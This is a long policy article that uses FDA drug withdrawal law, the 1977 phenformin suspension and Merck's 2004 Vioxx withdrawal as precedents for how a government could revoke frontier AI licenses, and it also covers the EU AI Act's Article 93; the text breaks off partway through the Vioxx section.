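# Withdrawal of approved drugs as a precedent for revoking frontier AI licenses

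## How a drug approval ends, and what an AI license would be

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug, and the agency can later withdraw that approval. People who want governments to license the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cite the FDA as a model. A license is a weak safeguard if the authority that granted it cannot revoke it. The United States has never revoked a license of this kind for AI because it has never issued one, but it has a long record of withdrawing drugs that patients, doctors and companies had come to depend on.

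### What an approval permits

The U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) bans anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an FDA approval for it is in effect. The approval lifts the ban for the uses on the drug's label, which are called indications. One drug may have several.

To win approval today, a company must show that its drug is safe and offer "substantial evidence" that it works. The U.S. Code (2020) defines that phrase as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. One good trial can be enough if the FDA has other evidence to confirm it. The effectiveness requirement dates from 1962. Before then the FDA judged only safety, so it had to re-examine thousands of older drugs, and much of the law on withdrawal developed from that review.

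A drug approval has no expiry date. The company does not have to renew it, and the FDA does not have to decide periodically whether the drug should stay approved. The drug stays on sale unless someone goes through a procedure to withdraw or suspend the approval. The FDA then removes the drug from its list of approved products for as long as the withdrawal or suspension lasts, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Removal of a drug product from the list* (2001).

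### The ordinary procedure, step by step

Section 505(e) of the Act governs withdrawal of approval. The health secretary "shall" withdraw an approval, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, on finding any one of these:

- experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe in its approved use;
- new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe";
- new information, again taken together with the old, leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works;
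- the company failed to file certain patent information within 30 days of a written notice;
- the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

The difference between the first two grounds matters because the FDA can win without proving that a drug is dangerous, by showing that the old case for its safety no longer holds up.

Other grounds permit but do not require withdrawal: bad record-keeping, an inadequate factory, or a misleading label. If the problem is with the factory or label, the company first gets written notice and a reasonable time to fix it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* adds more grounds, including clinical trials that failed to protect their human subjects and applications that left out a study without explaining why.

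The word "shall" in section 505(e) is weaker than it sounds, because it binds the secretary only after a finding, which comes at the end of the process. The section sets no date by which the FDA must begin. In 2014 a federal appeals court split over near-identical wording for animal drugs, and the majority let the agency decline to pursue withdrawal of drugs whose safety it had itself questioned.

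When the FDA does begin to withdraw a drug's approval, its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), which also approves drugs, handles the process. CDER's director sends the company a notice of opportunity for a hearing, with the reasons and proposed grounds for withdrawal, and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice also applies to companies that make identical or similar products.

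The company then has 30 days to request a hearing in writing. If it misses the deadline, it loses the right to a hearing, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing* (1979) allows no extension. The Code also gives the company 60 days from the notice's publication to file the studies it relies on, with protocols and raw data. If the dispute is about effectiveness, only adequate and well-controlled clinical studies count, unless the FDA has already waived part of that standard. The company must file all of these studies, including any unfavorable analyses, and explain point by point how each meets the FDA's criteria. Data submitted later generally can't earn a hearing, unless they come from well-controlled studies already under way when the notice appeared.

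A company that requests a hearing gets one only if it identifies a "genuine and substantial issue of fact." The FDA will not hold a hearing on a question of policy or law, or on a fact that would not change the result. CDER drafts a ruling on the request, and the FDA Commissioner decides. The Commissioner may not refuse a hearing on an issue if CDER recommends one. If CDER recommends refusing a hearing altogether, its staff must stay out of the Commissioner's deliberations.

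Refusing a hearing can also take time. If CDER's notice gave its reasons only in general terms, or if the company has filed the right type of evidence, the FDA must first send the company a proposed order denying the hearing and wait up to 60 days for an answer. The Commissioner can also cancel the notice if the company's evidence shows that the grounds for it were wrong.

Up to this point, nearly every deadline set in days applies to the company. The agency rules on hearing requests "as soon as possible." A company that contests a refusal to approve its drug gets a hearing within 90 days after the time for requesting one runs out, unless the two sides agree otherwise. For a withdrawal, the hearing begins "as soon as practicable." This difference has some logic, since delay hurts a company shut out of the market but not one already selling. But because the drug normally stays on sale while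 the case runs, a company resisting withdrawal has an incentive to take as much time as it can.

The formal hearing somewhat resembles a trial, with a presiding officer, witnesses and a fixed list of issues. A company may ask instead for a hearing before a board of inquiry, an advisory committee (outside experts whose votes do not bind the FDA) or the Commissioner. In a formal hearing, the presiding officer issues an initial decision, which the parties can contest within the agency. The final order must include the findings it is based on. Generic copies usually lose approval along with the original. The FDA's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lets their makers comment on the proposal and take part in the hearing, but does not give them a separate hearing on the same question.

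A company that loses has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The judges must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. "Substantial evidence" has its looser, general legal meaning here, since the strict definition, which requires controlled trials, applies only to approval and withdrawal. The company usually cannot raise an objection that it did not raise before the agency. Filing the appeal does not suspend the withdrawal unless the court orders it, but the Commissioner may choose to delay the withdrawal while litigation is pending. Withdrawal need not be permanent, because the U.S. Code requires the secretary to reinstate an approval when the facts justify it.

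### Who has to prove what

The company bears the burden of proof at a hearing on a drug's safety or effectiveness, because the Code of Federal Regulations (1979) places it on whoever contends that the product is safe or effective. Approval does not shift that burden. Formally, a company defending a drug that has sold for twenty years has to prove the same thing as when it applied.

That rule applies at the hearing itself, but two court decisions from the 1970s deal with the stage before it, when the FDA wants to avoid a hearing.

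The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973) arose from the 1962 amendments. Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA had let more than 9,000 drug applications take effect on safety evidence alone, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still in use. Congress gave manufacturers two years to find evidence that the drugs worked. The FDA then had the National Academy of Sciences convene expert panels to review them class by class.

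One of the drugs was Lutrexin, made by Hynson. The FDA had told the company at the outset that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but under the 1938 Act it had no power to stop the drug for that reason. After 1962 Hynson sent in more evidence, which the panel found still inadequate. The FDA gave notice of withdrawal. When Hynson asked for a hearing, the Commissioner refused and withdrew the approval.

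The justices upheld the FDA's power to refuse a formal hearing when it is clear from the outset that a company has offered no evidence that, on its face, meets the statutory standard as FDA regulations define it. Letters from satisfied doctors would not be enough, however many there were, because they are not controlled trials. But the justices agreed with the court below that Hynson's submission was good enough to earn a hearing. The FDA can therefore refuse a hearing most easily when a company has nothing resembling a proper trial. A company with a flawed or disputed trial will probably get a hearing.

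In *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Leventhal (1974) addressed the agency's side of the burden. Hess & Clark and Vineland Laboratories sold pellets of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that farmers implanted in the ears of cattle to make them gain weight on less feed. Scientists had known for years that DES could cause cancer. The law barred carcinogenic animal drugs unless an approved test found no residue in the meat, and the approved test had long found none. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture began using a different, apparently more sensitive test, which detected small amounts of DES in beef livers.

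In June 1972 the FDA published a notice that formally proposed withdrawal but in substance invited information for a public hearing. That August the agency withdrew approval of DES feed mixes but left the pellets approved, pending a study of implants with radioactive tracers. The study started in October, and its results reached the Commissioner on April 16, 1973. In an order eleven days later, he withdrew approval of the pellets and refused the makers a hearing because their replies to the 1972 notice, written before the study began, had raised no issue that required one.

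The court threw the order out. Leventhal wrote that an agency that wants to act without a hearing must first give the company the facts it relies on and a real chance to dispute them. The FDA must first present new evidence and explain what it shows about the drug's safety. The company has to prove that its drug is safe only after the FDA has done this. Leventhal rejected the FDA's argument that the companies could not raise any factual dispute because they had no adequate safety tests of their own. A company can use affidavits and expert criticism to dispute the agency's initial case, and it needs full tests only after the agency has made that case.

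The FDA also had to connect the residue it had found to ordinary use of the pellets, and to offer some evidence that a residue of that kind, in that amount, might be a hazard. Pointing out that DES is a carcinogen was not enough. The companies said that impurities in the specially made test pellets might have produced the residue, and that the study had found a chemically altered form of DES that might be harmless.

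*Hess & Clark* concerned an animal drug, and Leventhal warned against assuming that the FDA must proceed the same way when the issue is effectiveness. In his reading of *Hynson*, precise regulations and a finding that the company's study was conclusively deficient had already supplied the agency's opening case. On paper, at least, this should make an ineffective drug easier to remove than a harmful one. If the regulations define acceptable proof of effectiveness in detail, the FDA can begin by showing that the company's file lacks it, whereas removing a drug for harm requires the agency to produce new evidence and link it to the approved use.

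### Withdrawal, suspension, recall and exit

News reports tend to use "pulled" or "withdrawn" for several legally distinct events. Withdrawal of approval ends the permission to sell a drug, while suspension stops it temporarily. The secretary can suspend approval before any hearing after finding an imminent hazard to public health, but cannot delegate that power.

A recall removes particular batches, or every unit of a product, from pharmacies and warehouses, often because of contamination or a manufacturing fault, but leaves the drug's approval in place. The FDA still appears to have no general power to order a recall of an ordinary drug. Congress has given it that power over medical devices, biological products, food and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids. For other drugs, the FDA can request a recall, and a company that refuses risks a public warning or a court case in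 which the government seeks to seize the goods.

A company can also withdraw a drug voluntarily. It may stop selling the drug and keep its approval, or it may ask the FDA to withdraw the approval of a drug it no longer markets. The FDA will do so if no ground for a contested withdrawal applies, and the company can apply again later.

The Code of Federal Regulations also has a route between exit and contest, still in force in July 2026. The FDA may tell a company that a problem looks serious enough for the drug to leave the market, and ask it to waive its hearing and remove the product itself. If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval in a notice that briefly gives both sides' views of the reasons. The FDA avoids a contest that could take years, and the company avoids a formal ruling against its product. But nobody tests the evidence, and the public may never learn which side had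 the better case.

### Accelerated approval before 2023

Under the ordinary route, the company has to prove that its drug works before selling it. Accelerated approval relaxes this requirement for drugs that treat serious conditions. The FDA may approve such a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor growth that stands in for what patients care about, usually living longer or feeling better. The surrogate must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA can also rely on an intermediate clinical result, which matters in itself but falls short of the final benefit.

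In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real. In its rules, the FDA expected this trial to usually be under way by the time of approval, and it required the company to pursue the trial with due diligence. This arrangement gives patients the drug years earlier, but some of them will get a drug that does not work. It is fair to them only if the FDA can withdraw the approval.

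The FDA's *Withdrawal procedures*, section 314.530 of its regulations, was supposed to let the agency withdraw a drug on any of six grounds. The most important was that the confirmatory trial "fails to verify clinical benefit." The others were failure to carry out the trial with due diligence, inadequate restrictions on use, breach of those restrictions, misleading promotion, and other evidence that the drug was not shown to be safe or effective. A parallel rule applied to biological products such as antibodies and vaccines.

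The failed-trial ground makes the FDA's opening task much easier. The agency can point out that the company promised evidence and the trial did not provide it. It does not have to show that the drug is harmful or useless.

The procedure was lighter as well, at least in the company's half of it:

| | Ordinary approval | Accelerated approval before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's time to request a hearing | 30 days from publication of the notice | 15 days from receipt of the notice |
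| Company's time to file its evidence | 60 days from publication | 30 days from receipt |
| Screening of the request | Refusal possible if there is no genuine issue of fact | None in the rule |
| Type of hearing | Formal and trial-like | Less formal, with an advisory committee present |
| CDER staff advising the Commissioner | Barred on issues where CDER opposes a hearing | Permitted |
| FDA's deadline for starting the hearing | "As soon as practicable" | None in the rule |

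The faster route does less well in this comparison. Its rule halved the company's deadlines but set none for the agency, and it dropped the screening step that the Supreme Court had approved in *Hynson*. Under section 314.530, a company that asked in time got a notice of hearing even if it had no real dispute of fact to raise. Until the end of 2022, the U.S. Code required the FDA's regulations on these withdrawals to include "an opportunity for an informal hearing."

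At the hearing, the committee, the presiding officer and up to three representatives from each side could ask questions. The committee then gave its advice, and the FDA made the final decision. Witten (2023), who had just run such a hearing for the FDA, described this procedure in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. Congress had already changed the procedure in a law of December 29, 2022, but the change did not apply to cases in which the FDA had already published its notice.

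### What a frontier AI license would be

From here on, "frontier AI license" means a government permission that a developer must hold before it trains or deploys one of the most capable AI models. Like a drug approval, it would be an exception to a general ban, granted to those who satisfy the regulator. A requirement only to register with an authority or publish safety documents falls short of a license, because a developer who has met it can go ahead without anyone's consent.

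The authority could revoke a license, which ends it, or suspend it, which stops it temporarily. The effect of either would depend on what the license covers. Revoking a license to train would stop work on the next model but leave the current one running. Revoking a license to deploy would affect the model customers use today, so it is closer to withdrawing a drug. A legislature would also have to choose whether the license expires unless renewed or, like a drug approval, lasts until someone acts to end it.

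As of October 2026, no US federal statute requires such a license, so a developer can train and sell a frontier model without prior approval from a federal regulator. State law has moved toward disclosure. California's frontier AI act of 2025, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents or face civil penalties, but it does not require them to get prior approval.

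The European Union does not license frontier models either, but its AI Act gives the European Commission a power over models already on the market that has an effect similar to revocation. Since August 2, 2025, the Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk." A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

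Under Article 93 the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate," request that a provider come into compliance, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems rather than for models, and it distinguishes them much as drug law does. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to copies customers already have and can include disabling them.

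The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it makes a request. If the model poses systemic risk, the Commission can also accept binding commitments from the provider and take no further action. The provider has a right to be heard first, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can waive this in an urgent case. A drug company facing ordinary withdrawal has 30 days just to request a hearing.

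## Phenformin, 1977: an emergency suspension

On July 25, 1977, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, suspended the approval of phenformin, a diabetes pill, before a hearing. He was the first secretary to use this power, which Congress had granted in 1962.

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with adult-onset diabetes who did not depend on insulin and who could not or would not eat less. It let them keep a looser diet and put off starting insulin. About 385,000 Americans were taking it in 1977. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. According to *Metformin myths, misunderstandings and lessons from history*, a report had linked the drug to lactic acidosis by 1959 but attracted little interest. Reports of cases and deaths increased in the 1970s.

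### From the committee's vote to the end of sales

In October 1976 the FDA's advisory committee on endocrinology and metabolism voted unanimously to recommend taking phenformin off the market. The FDA did not begin formal withdrawal proceedings for another six months. In the meantime, in January 1977, the drug got a new label, which the manufacturers said would reduce the number of cases of lactic acidosis.

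On April 22, 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organization, petitioned Califano to suspend phenformin as an imminent hazard. A week later he asked the FDA for its views. On May 6 the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, the forerunner of CDER, opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to start on October 5. On May 13 the FDA also held a public hearing on the petition, a much more limited proceeding than a formal hearing, where manufacturers, medical associations and individual doctors gave their views.

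The FDA Commissioner sent Califano an analysis of the drug's risks, with options and recommendations, on June 27 and again on July 18. Califano signed the suspension order a week after the second report. He gave the manufacturers 90 days, until October 23, to end general marketing. He also set up a voluntary system of limited distribution for the small number of patients whose benefit from phenformin outweighed the risk. The ordinary withdrawal case continued at the same time.

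The emergency route was quick only by comparison. Califano decided 94 days after the petition, and general sales ended about a year after the committee's vote.

### Five criteria for an imminent hazard

Section 505(e) does not define "imminent hazard." An FDA regulation of the time described it as a hazard that needs correcting at once to prevent injury, and that should not continue while a hearing takes place. Under that regulation, the secretary did not have to wait for the injury to happen. Califano's order used five criteria of its own, which Judge Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, set out when he ruled on a challenge to it:

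1. How severe is the harm that the drug could cause while ordinary withdrawal proceedings run their course? About half of the patients who developed lactic acidosis died.
2. How likely is that harm during the same period? The Bureau of Drugs projected between 4 and 60 deaths a month.
3. What risk would current patients face if the drug disappeared at once, given the other treatments and the time needed to change? Doctors could turn to insulin, stricter diets or other drugs, but patients needed time to switch, and a few had good reason to stay on phenformin. The 90 days and the limited supply dealt with this.
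4. How likely is it that the ordinary proceedings will end in withdrawal anyway? The advisory committee had been unanimous and the Bureau of Drugs had already moved to withdraw approval. Phenformin had also gone off the market in Norway and Canada after cases there, and several diabetes clinics in major American hospitals had stopped using it.
5. Could anything else protect the public? The main alternative was the new label. Califano concluded that labeling "cannot be expected to achieve a needed reduction" in use within a reasonable time.

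The first two criteria measure the danger over the time ordinary withdrawal would take. On this test, a drug that kills a few people each month is a bigger hazard if the hearing will last a year than if it will last a month. A slower ordinary procedure is therefore easier to justify bypassing.

The fourth criterion, by contrast, discourages early suspension, because the secretary has to predict how the ordinary case will end, which is hard before the FDA's staff have built one. In 1977 they had already done most of that work. The secretary also has to predict his own department's decision, so a manufacturer could reasonably complain that he had made up his mind before the hearing.

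The third criterion mattered in practice. *Adverse Reactions in Changing From Phenformin Therapy* (Robinson and Leonard, 1978) reported two major reactions in patients who had switched to tolazamide, another diabetes pill, after the ban. One was an 83-year-old man who had taken phenformin for four years and went to an emergency room four days after the change. These cases show that taking away a dangerous drug can also injure people, though two are too few to show how often switching did harm.

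### The numbers in the order

The Bureau of Drugs based its estimates on manufacturers' information, foreign research, studies at university medical centers and reports from individual hospitals. It estimated that phenformin caused 0.25 to 4 cases of lactic acidosis per 1,000 users per year. With half of these cases fatal, that means 0.125 to 2 deaths per 1,000 users per year. For 385,000 users, that is about 48 to 770 deaths a year, or 4 to 64 a month, close to the Bureau's range of 4 to 60.

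Califano wrote in his order that ordinary withdrawal would take another six to twelve months, and that between 10 and 700 people could die in that time. The top of that range is about right, since 60 deaths a month for twelve months is 720, but the bottom is too low, since 4 a month for six months is 24. Corcoran repeated both sets of figures without noting the mismatch. The Bureau may have expected doctors to prescribe less phenformin as the case went on, but that should have lowered the top of the range too.

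The mismatch matters less than the range of the estimates, the highest of which was sixteen times the lowest. By the time phenformin left the market, the medical literature contained 306 documented cases of lactic acidosis linked to it. Even the Bureau's lowest rate implies about 96 cases a year among 385,000 users, so its estimates can be right only if most cases never reached the literature. That is plausible, because doctors often fail to recognize or report side effects, but it left the incidence open to dispute. Califano acknowledged "conflicting testimony" on how common the condition was.

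But his argument did not depend on the high estimate. The order put phenformin's death rate at 5 to 80 times that of other widely used drugs that sometimes kill patients who take them properly. These figures imply that the comparison drugs killed about 25 people per million users a year. Even the Bureau's lowest estimate for phenformin was five times that rate.

The estimate of six to twelve months was too optimistic. The FDA did not withdraw phenformin's approval until November 15, 1978, nearly sixteen months after the suspension order. It might have moved faster if the drug had still been on general sale, but if it had taken just as long, roughly 60 to 940 people would have died in that time, based on the Bureau's monthly figures.

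### The doctors and patients who sued

Seven diabetes doctors and six patients taking phenformin sued Califano on August 29, 1977. They asked the federal district court in Washington for a preliminary injunction to block the order while the case went on. To get it, they had to show that they would probably win and that they would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Judge Corcoran also had to weigh the harm to others and the public interest.

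The plaintiffs would have had difficulty winning, because a court can overturn such a decision only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. They argued that Califano had used the wrong standard, that the timeline showed no emergency, and that he had no authority to suspend the drug the way he did. They did not ask Corcoran to settle the medical dispute at that stage.

The plaintiffs read the standard as requiring a crisis, and they had some good material from 1962 to support them. A Senate committee report from that year described the suspension power as one for "the exceptional case of an emergency" that the secretary could not correct by other means. The Senate debate included a warning that it should be used only "under the most extreme conditions and with the utmost care."

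Corcoran disagreed. He drew on court decisions about pesticides, which the government could also suspend for an imminent hazard. The judges in those cases had refused to limit the term to crises. They had held that it was enough for serious harm to be substantially likely during the time the ordinary proceedings would realistically take. Califano's five criteria were consistent with that reading.

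The plaintiffs argued that most of the data had been around for years, so if phenformin was an emergency in July 1977, it should have been one long before. Corcoran answered that the estimate of the danger was new, even if the raw data might be old. The FDA said it had worked out the size of the risk only after an extensive re-evaluation following the May hearing, and old data could support an imminent hazard finding in those circumstances. Corcoran added that the sharp disagreement among respectable experts did not make Califano's choice arbitrary.

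This was a sensible ruling, though it was lenient about the FDA's earlier inaction. If Corcoran had decided otherwise, every month a regulator hesitated would have weakened its power to act later, and the people at risk would have borne the consequences. But a regulator can nearly always re-analyze old data, so the ruling does little to stop a secretary from declaring an emergency whenever it suits him.

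The plaintiffs also objected to the 90-day delay. Calling a drug an imminent hazard is clearly hard to reconcile with leaving it on sale for three months. By the Bureau's own figures, 12 to 180 people would die in that time if doctors kept prescribing it as before. The plaintiffs objected to the limited distribution system too, calling it unprecedented and unlawful.

Corcoran concluded that an emergency suspension could include a wind-down period. He pointed out that no secretary had used the power before, so any way of using it would be unprecedented. The statute says that the secretary "may" suspend an approval immediately, but does not require it. Corcoran could not believe that Congress meant the only choices to be an instant, total ban or nothing. He found it "eminently reasonable" to give most patients an orderly change of treatment and to make an exception for the few who needed the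 drug.

Corcoran also rejected the plaintiffs' due process claim, because the statute plainly allows suspension before a hearing. Four of the thirteen had already testified at the May hearing, and three others had sent written comments. The harm to patients who would lose the drug troubled him most, but he decided that the possible deaths from its use outweighed that harm. He refused the injunction on October 21, two days before general marketing was due to end.

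The judge assumed for the time being that the Bureau's projections were valid, but he did not rule that Califano had the science right. He noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs later proved the projections baseless. He also denied the government's request for summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, because important facts were still in dispute.

### Why the power has stayed rare

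Phenformin appears to be the only drug that a secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) that suspensions are rare and that the FDA had never combined one with a proposed withdrawal before August 2025, when the agency suspended a vaccine license under a separate law. The second claim overlooks phenformin, but it suggests that nothing similar happened between 1977 and 2025.

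One reason is that a member of the president's cabinet has to make the finding and cannot delegate it. FDA scientists can recommend a suspension, and the Commissioner can endorse it, but the cabinet member will take the blame if patients suffer without the drug or a court finds the evidence too weak.

But the non-delegation rule can't be the whole explanation, since a later petition did reach a secretary and failed on its merits. In 1984 the Health Research Group asked Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, to remove two anti-inflammatory drugs, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, from the market. The group estimated that two blood disorders caused by the drugs killed 25.3 people per million users. FDA staff adjusted the English study behind that figure for differences between the English and American populations and arrived at 16 per million.

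The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* that she compared phenylbutazone with phenformin, whose death rate she put at 60 to 1,000 per million users. (This is about half the rate in Califano's order, which works out to 125 to 2,000 per million, but both ranges are far above the estimate of 16 for phenylbutazone.) She also cited the drugs that the department had used for comparison in 1977. Penicillin might kill 20 people per million through severe allergic reactions, and oral contraceptives 10 to 30 per million patient-years through blood clots. Phenylbutazone fell within the range of these drugs, so Heckler refused the petition seven months after the group filed it. Even the group's estimate of 25.3 was within that range.

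The first use of the power thus became a numerical test for the next one. The test is questionable because it compares deaths without comparing benefits. A risk worth taking for penicillin, which cures infections that can kill, may not be worth taking for an arthritis pill when safer ones exist. Heckler's figures also covered only two blood disorders, although FDA staff found that the drugs ranked relatively high among anti-inflammatories for fatal reactions overall.

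Heckler wanted new labels to address the danger, and FDA staff had recommended wording that would restrict the two anti-inflammatories to patients for whom safer drugs had failed. Califano had rejected labeling as too slow for phenformin. He had also counted Norway's and Canada's experience against that drug, whereas Heckler said that Norway, which had banned both anti-inflammatories, was applying its own legal standards.

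A secretary may also get results without using the power. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that a sudden suspension can give the FDA considerable leverage to obtain voluntary compliance. If companies comply under threat, the number of formal suspensions will understate the power's effect. The firm also expects companies to challenge suspensions in court, where the government can no longer count on judges to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, as they did until 2024. Corcoran's ruling offers a secretary only modest protection, because it was a preliminary decision by one district judge.

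The power came up again in 2026, in a lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone. Louisiana asked a federal court to block a 2023 change that let patients obtain the drug without an in-person visit. The FDA was still reviewing the drug's safety, and the judge asked whether it could act at once if it found a problem. Novielli quotes the agency's March 6 reply in *FDA admits in abortion pill lawsuit that HHS can suspend any drug*, an article for an anti-abortion news site. The FDA said it could issue no "interim orders" apart from the secretary's power to suspend. It could require the company to propose new restrictions, but how soon they took effect would depend largely on the company's cooperation. In its *Memorandum Ruling* (2026) of April 7, the court declined to block the change for now and paused the case until the FDA finished its review.

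## Vioxx, 2004: withdrawn by its maker

Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004, when about two million people were taking it. The company made the decision itself, a week after learning that patients on Vioxx in one of its trials had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo. An earlier trial had pointed to the same danger in March 2000. The FDA had not proposed to withdraw the drug, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services had not declared it an imminent hazard.

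Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen and naproxen. Most NSAIDs block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2, so Merck hoped it would spare the stomach.

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, after a six-month priority review, for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual cramps. Sandra Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004) that the application covered about 5,000 patients on the drug and showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. An FDA reviewer had still noted a theoretical risk of blood clots and written that only a larger database could settle the question. The enzyme COX-2 helps the body make a substance that prevents clots, while COX-1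 helps make one that promotes them, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 might make clots more likely.

The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a hearing on November 18, 2004, puts Vioxx sales in 2003 at $2.5 billion and the number of people who had taken the drug at about 20 million. Merck spent $160 million advertising it directly to consumers. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, spent more than $1 billion on Vioxx over the five years.

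### A trial with two explanations

Merck began the VIGOR trial before the approval to find out whether Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, at least twice what most users took, or to a common dose of naproxen. Patients stayed in the trial for about eight months on average. It had no placebo group, because that would have left people with a painful disease untreated. It also excluded patients who took low-dose aspirin to protect their hearts, since aspirin can itself make the stomach bleed.

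In the VIGOR trial, patients on Vioxx had less than half as many serious stomach events as patients on naproxen. But they had 18 non-fatal heart attacks, against 4 in the naproxen group, according to the review *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction*. Deaths from coronary heart disease were nearly equal, at 5 and 4. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* gives a relative risk of 2.37 for all cardiovascular events (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 4.06). People usually summarize VIGOR as a fivefold increase in heart attacks, which fairly describes the count but rests on only about two dozen cases.

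Doctors who read the trial in a journal saw a smaller gap in heart attacks between the Vioxx and naproxen groups. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier and colleagues, 2000) left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. In *Expression of Concern* (2005), the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, warned that inaccuracies in the data called some of the article's conclusions into question. Bombardier and colleagues replied that the three attacks happened after the planned cutoff date. The FDA had the fuller count by early 2001.

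VIGOR compared two active drugs, so the gap could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck concluded that naproxen was protective. Naproxen taken twice a day makes blood platelets less sticky, much as aspirin does, and people with rheumatoid arthritis have more to gain from that effect because they have more heart attacks than average. Merck also looked at two trials it was running in elderly patients with memory problems and found no difference in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo.

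If Vioxx was harmless and the fivefold gap was real, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford physician, told the senators that aspirin prevents only 20 to 35 percent, and that naproxen's effect on platelets wears off while aspirin's is permanent. By 2004, pooled observational studies put naproxen's benefit at about 14 percent. Naproxen could explain a small part of the gap at most, though with so few heart attacks, chance could also explain some of it.

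The comparison with placebo was Merck's best evidence. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told the Senate Finance Committee that data on more than 28,000 patients had shown no difference between Vioxx and either placebo or NSAIDs other than naproxen. But independent researchers who pooled the randomized trials in 2004 found that Vioxx had already more than doubled the risk of a heart attack in trials available by the end of 2000, and they saw little sign that the comparison drug mattered. Those trials included only 52 heart attacks, however, too few to rule out that the choice of comparison drug made a modest difference.

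### Twenty-two months over a label

Merck gave the FDA its VIGOR results in June 2000. In February 2001 the agency took them to its arthritis advisory committee, to which it had added two heart specialists. The committee advised the FDA to make sure all ongoing Vioxx trials could detect heart problems. FDA cardiology reviewer Shari Targum recommended putting the heart risk on the label and studying it further.

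The new label took effect on April 11, 2002, fourteen months after the committee met and twenty-two months after the FDA received the results. Kweder testified that such a change normally takes several months at most. Gilmartin said the delay came from the FDA's requests for more data, which Merck was supplying. Both agreed the evidence was confusing. It included a three-month trial comparing a lower dose of Vioxx with naproxen, in which very few of the roughly 6,000 patients had heart problems.

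Merck kept promoting the drug in the meantime. It issued a press release about the cardiovascular safety of Vioxx, and the FDA responded in a warning letter, calling the company's explanation of VIGOR "simply incomprehensible."

The eventual label described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose. It also reported the reassuring placebo data from the memory trials and listed the risk under "Precautions" instead of the more serious "Warnings." David Graham, associate director for science in CDER's Office of Drug Safety, said the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

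The FDA's weak legal position helps explain both the delay and the compromise. At the time, the agency could reject a company's proposed label wording, but it could not write the label itself. Kweder told another Senate committee in March 2005 that the FDA had to negotiate the language. The agency could order a new safety trial of a drug already on the market only in special cases, such as accelerated approval. If a company refused to cooperate, the FDA could accuse it in court of selling a misbranded drug or start withdrawal proceedings.

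Withdrawal was a weak threat in 2001. The FDA could have argued that VIGOR left Vioxx "not shown to be safe," but Merck had several large trials and there was real dispute about what they meant. Merck would almost certainly have gotten a hearing, and Vioxx would have stayed on sale throughout.

Kweder credited the "FDA's vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials" for the eventual discovery of the harm. This is generous to the agency, because Merck had planned the trials for other reasons, mostly to find new uses for Vioxx. Nobody ran a trial mainly to find out whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. The FDA did make sure that the trials tracked heart problems, and Merck agreed on a plan to analyze cardiovascular events across three large placebo-controlled trials, two of which were already under way.

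### One week in September

APPROVe, the trial that ended sales, tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps from returning. It assigned 2,586 patients with a history of polyps to 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo, for a planned three years. The dose was normal and a placebo cannot protect the heart, so the trial avoided both problems that had made VIGOR hard to interpret.

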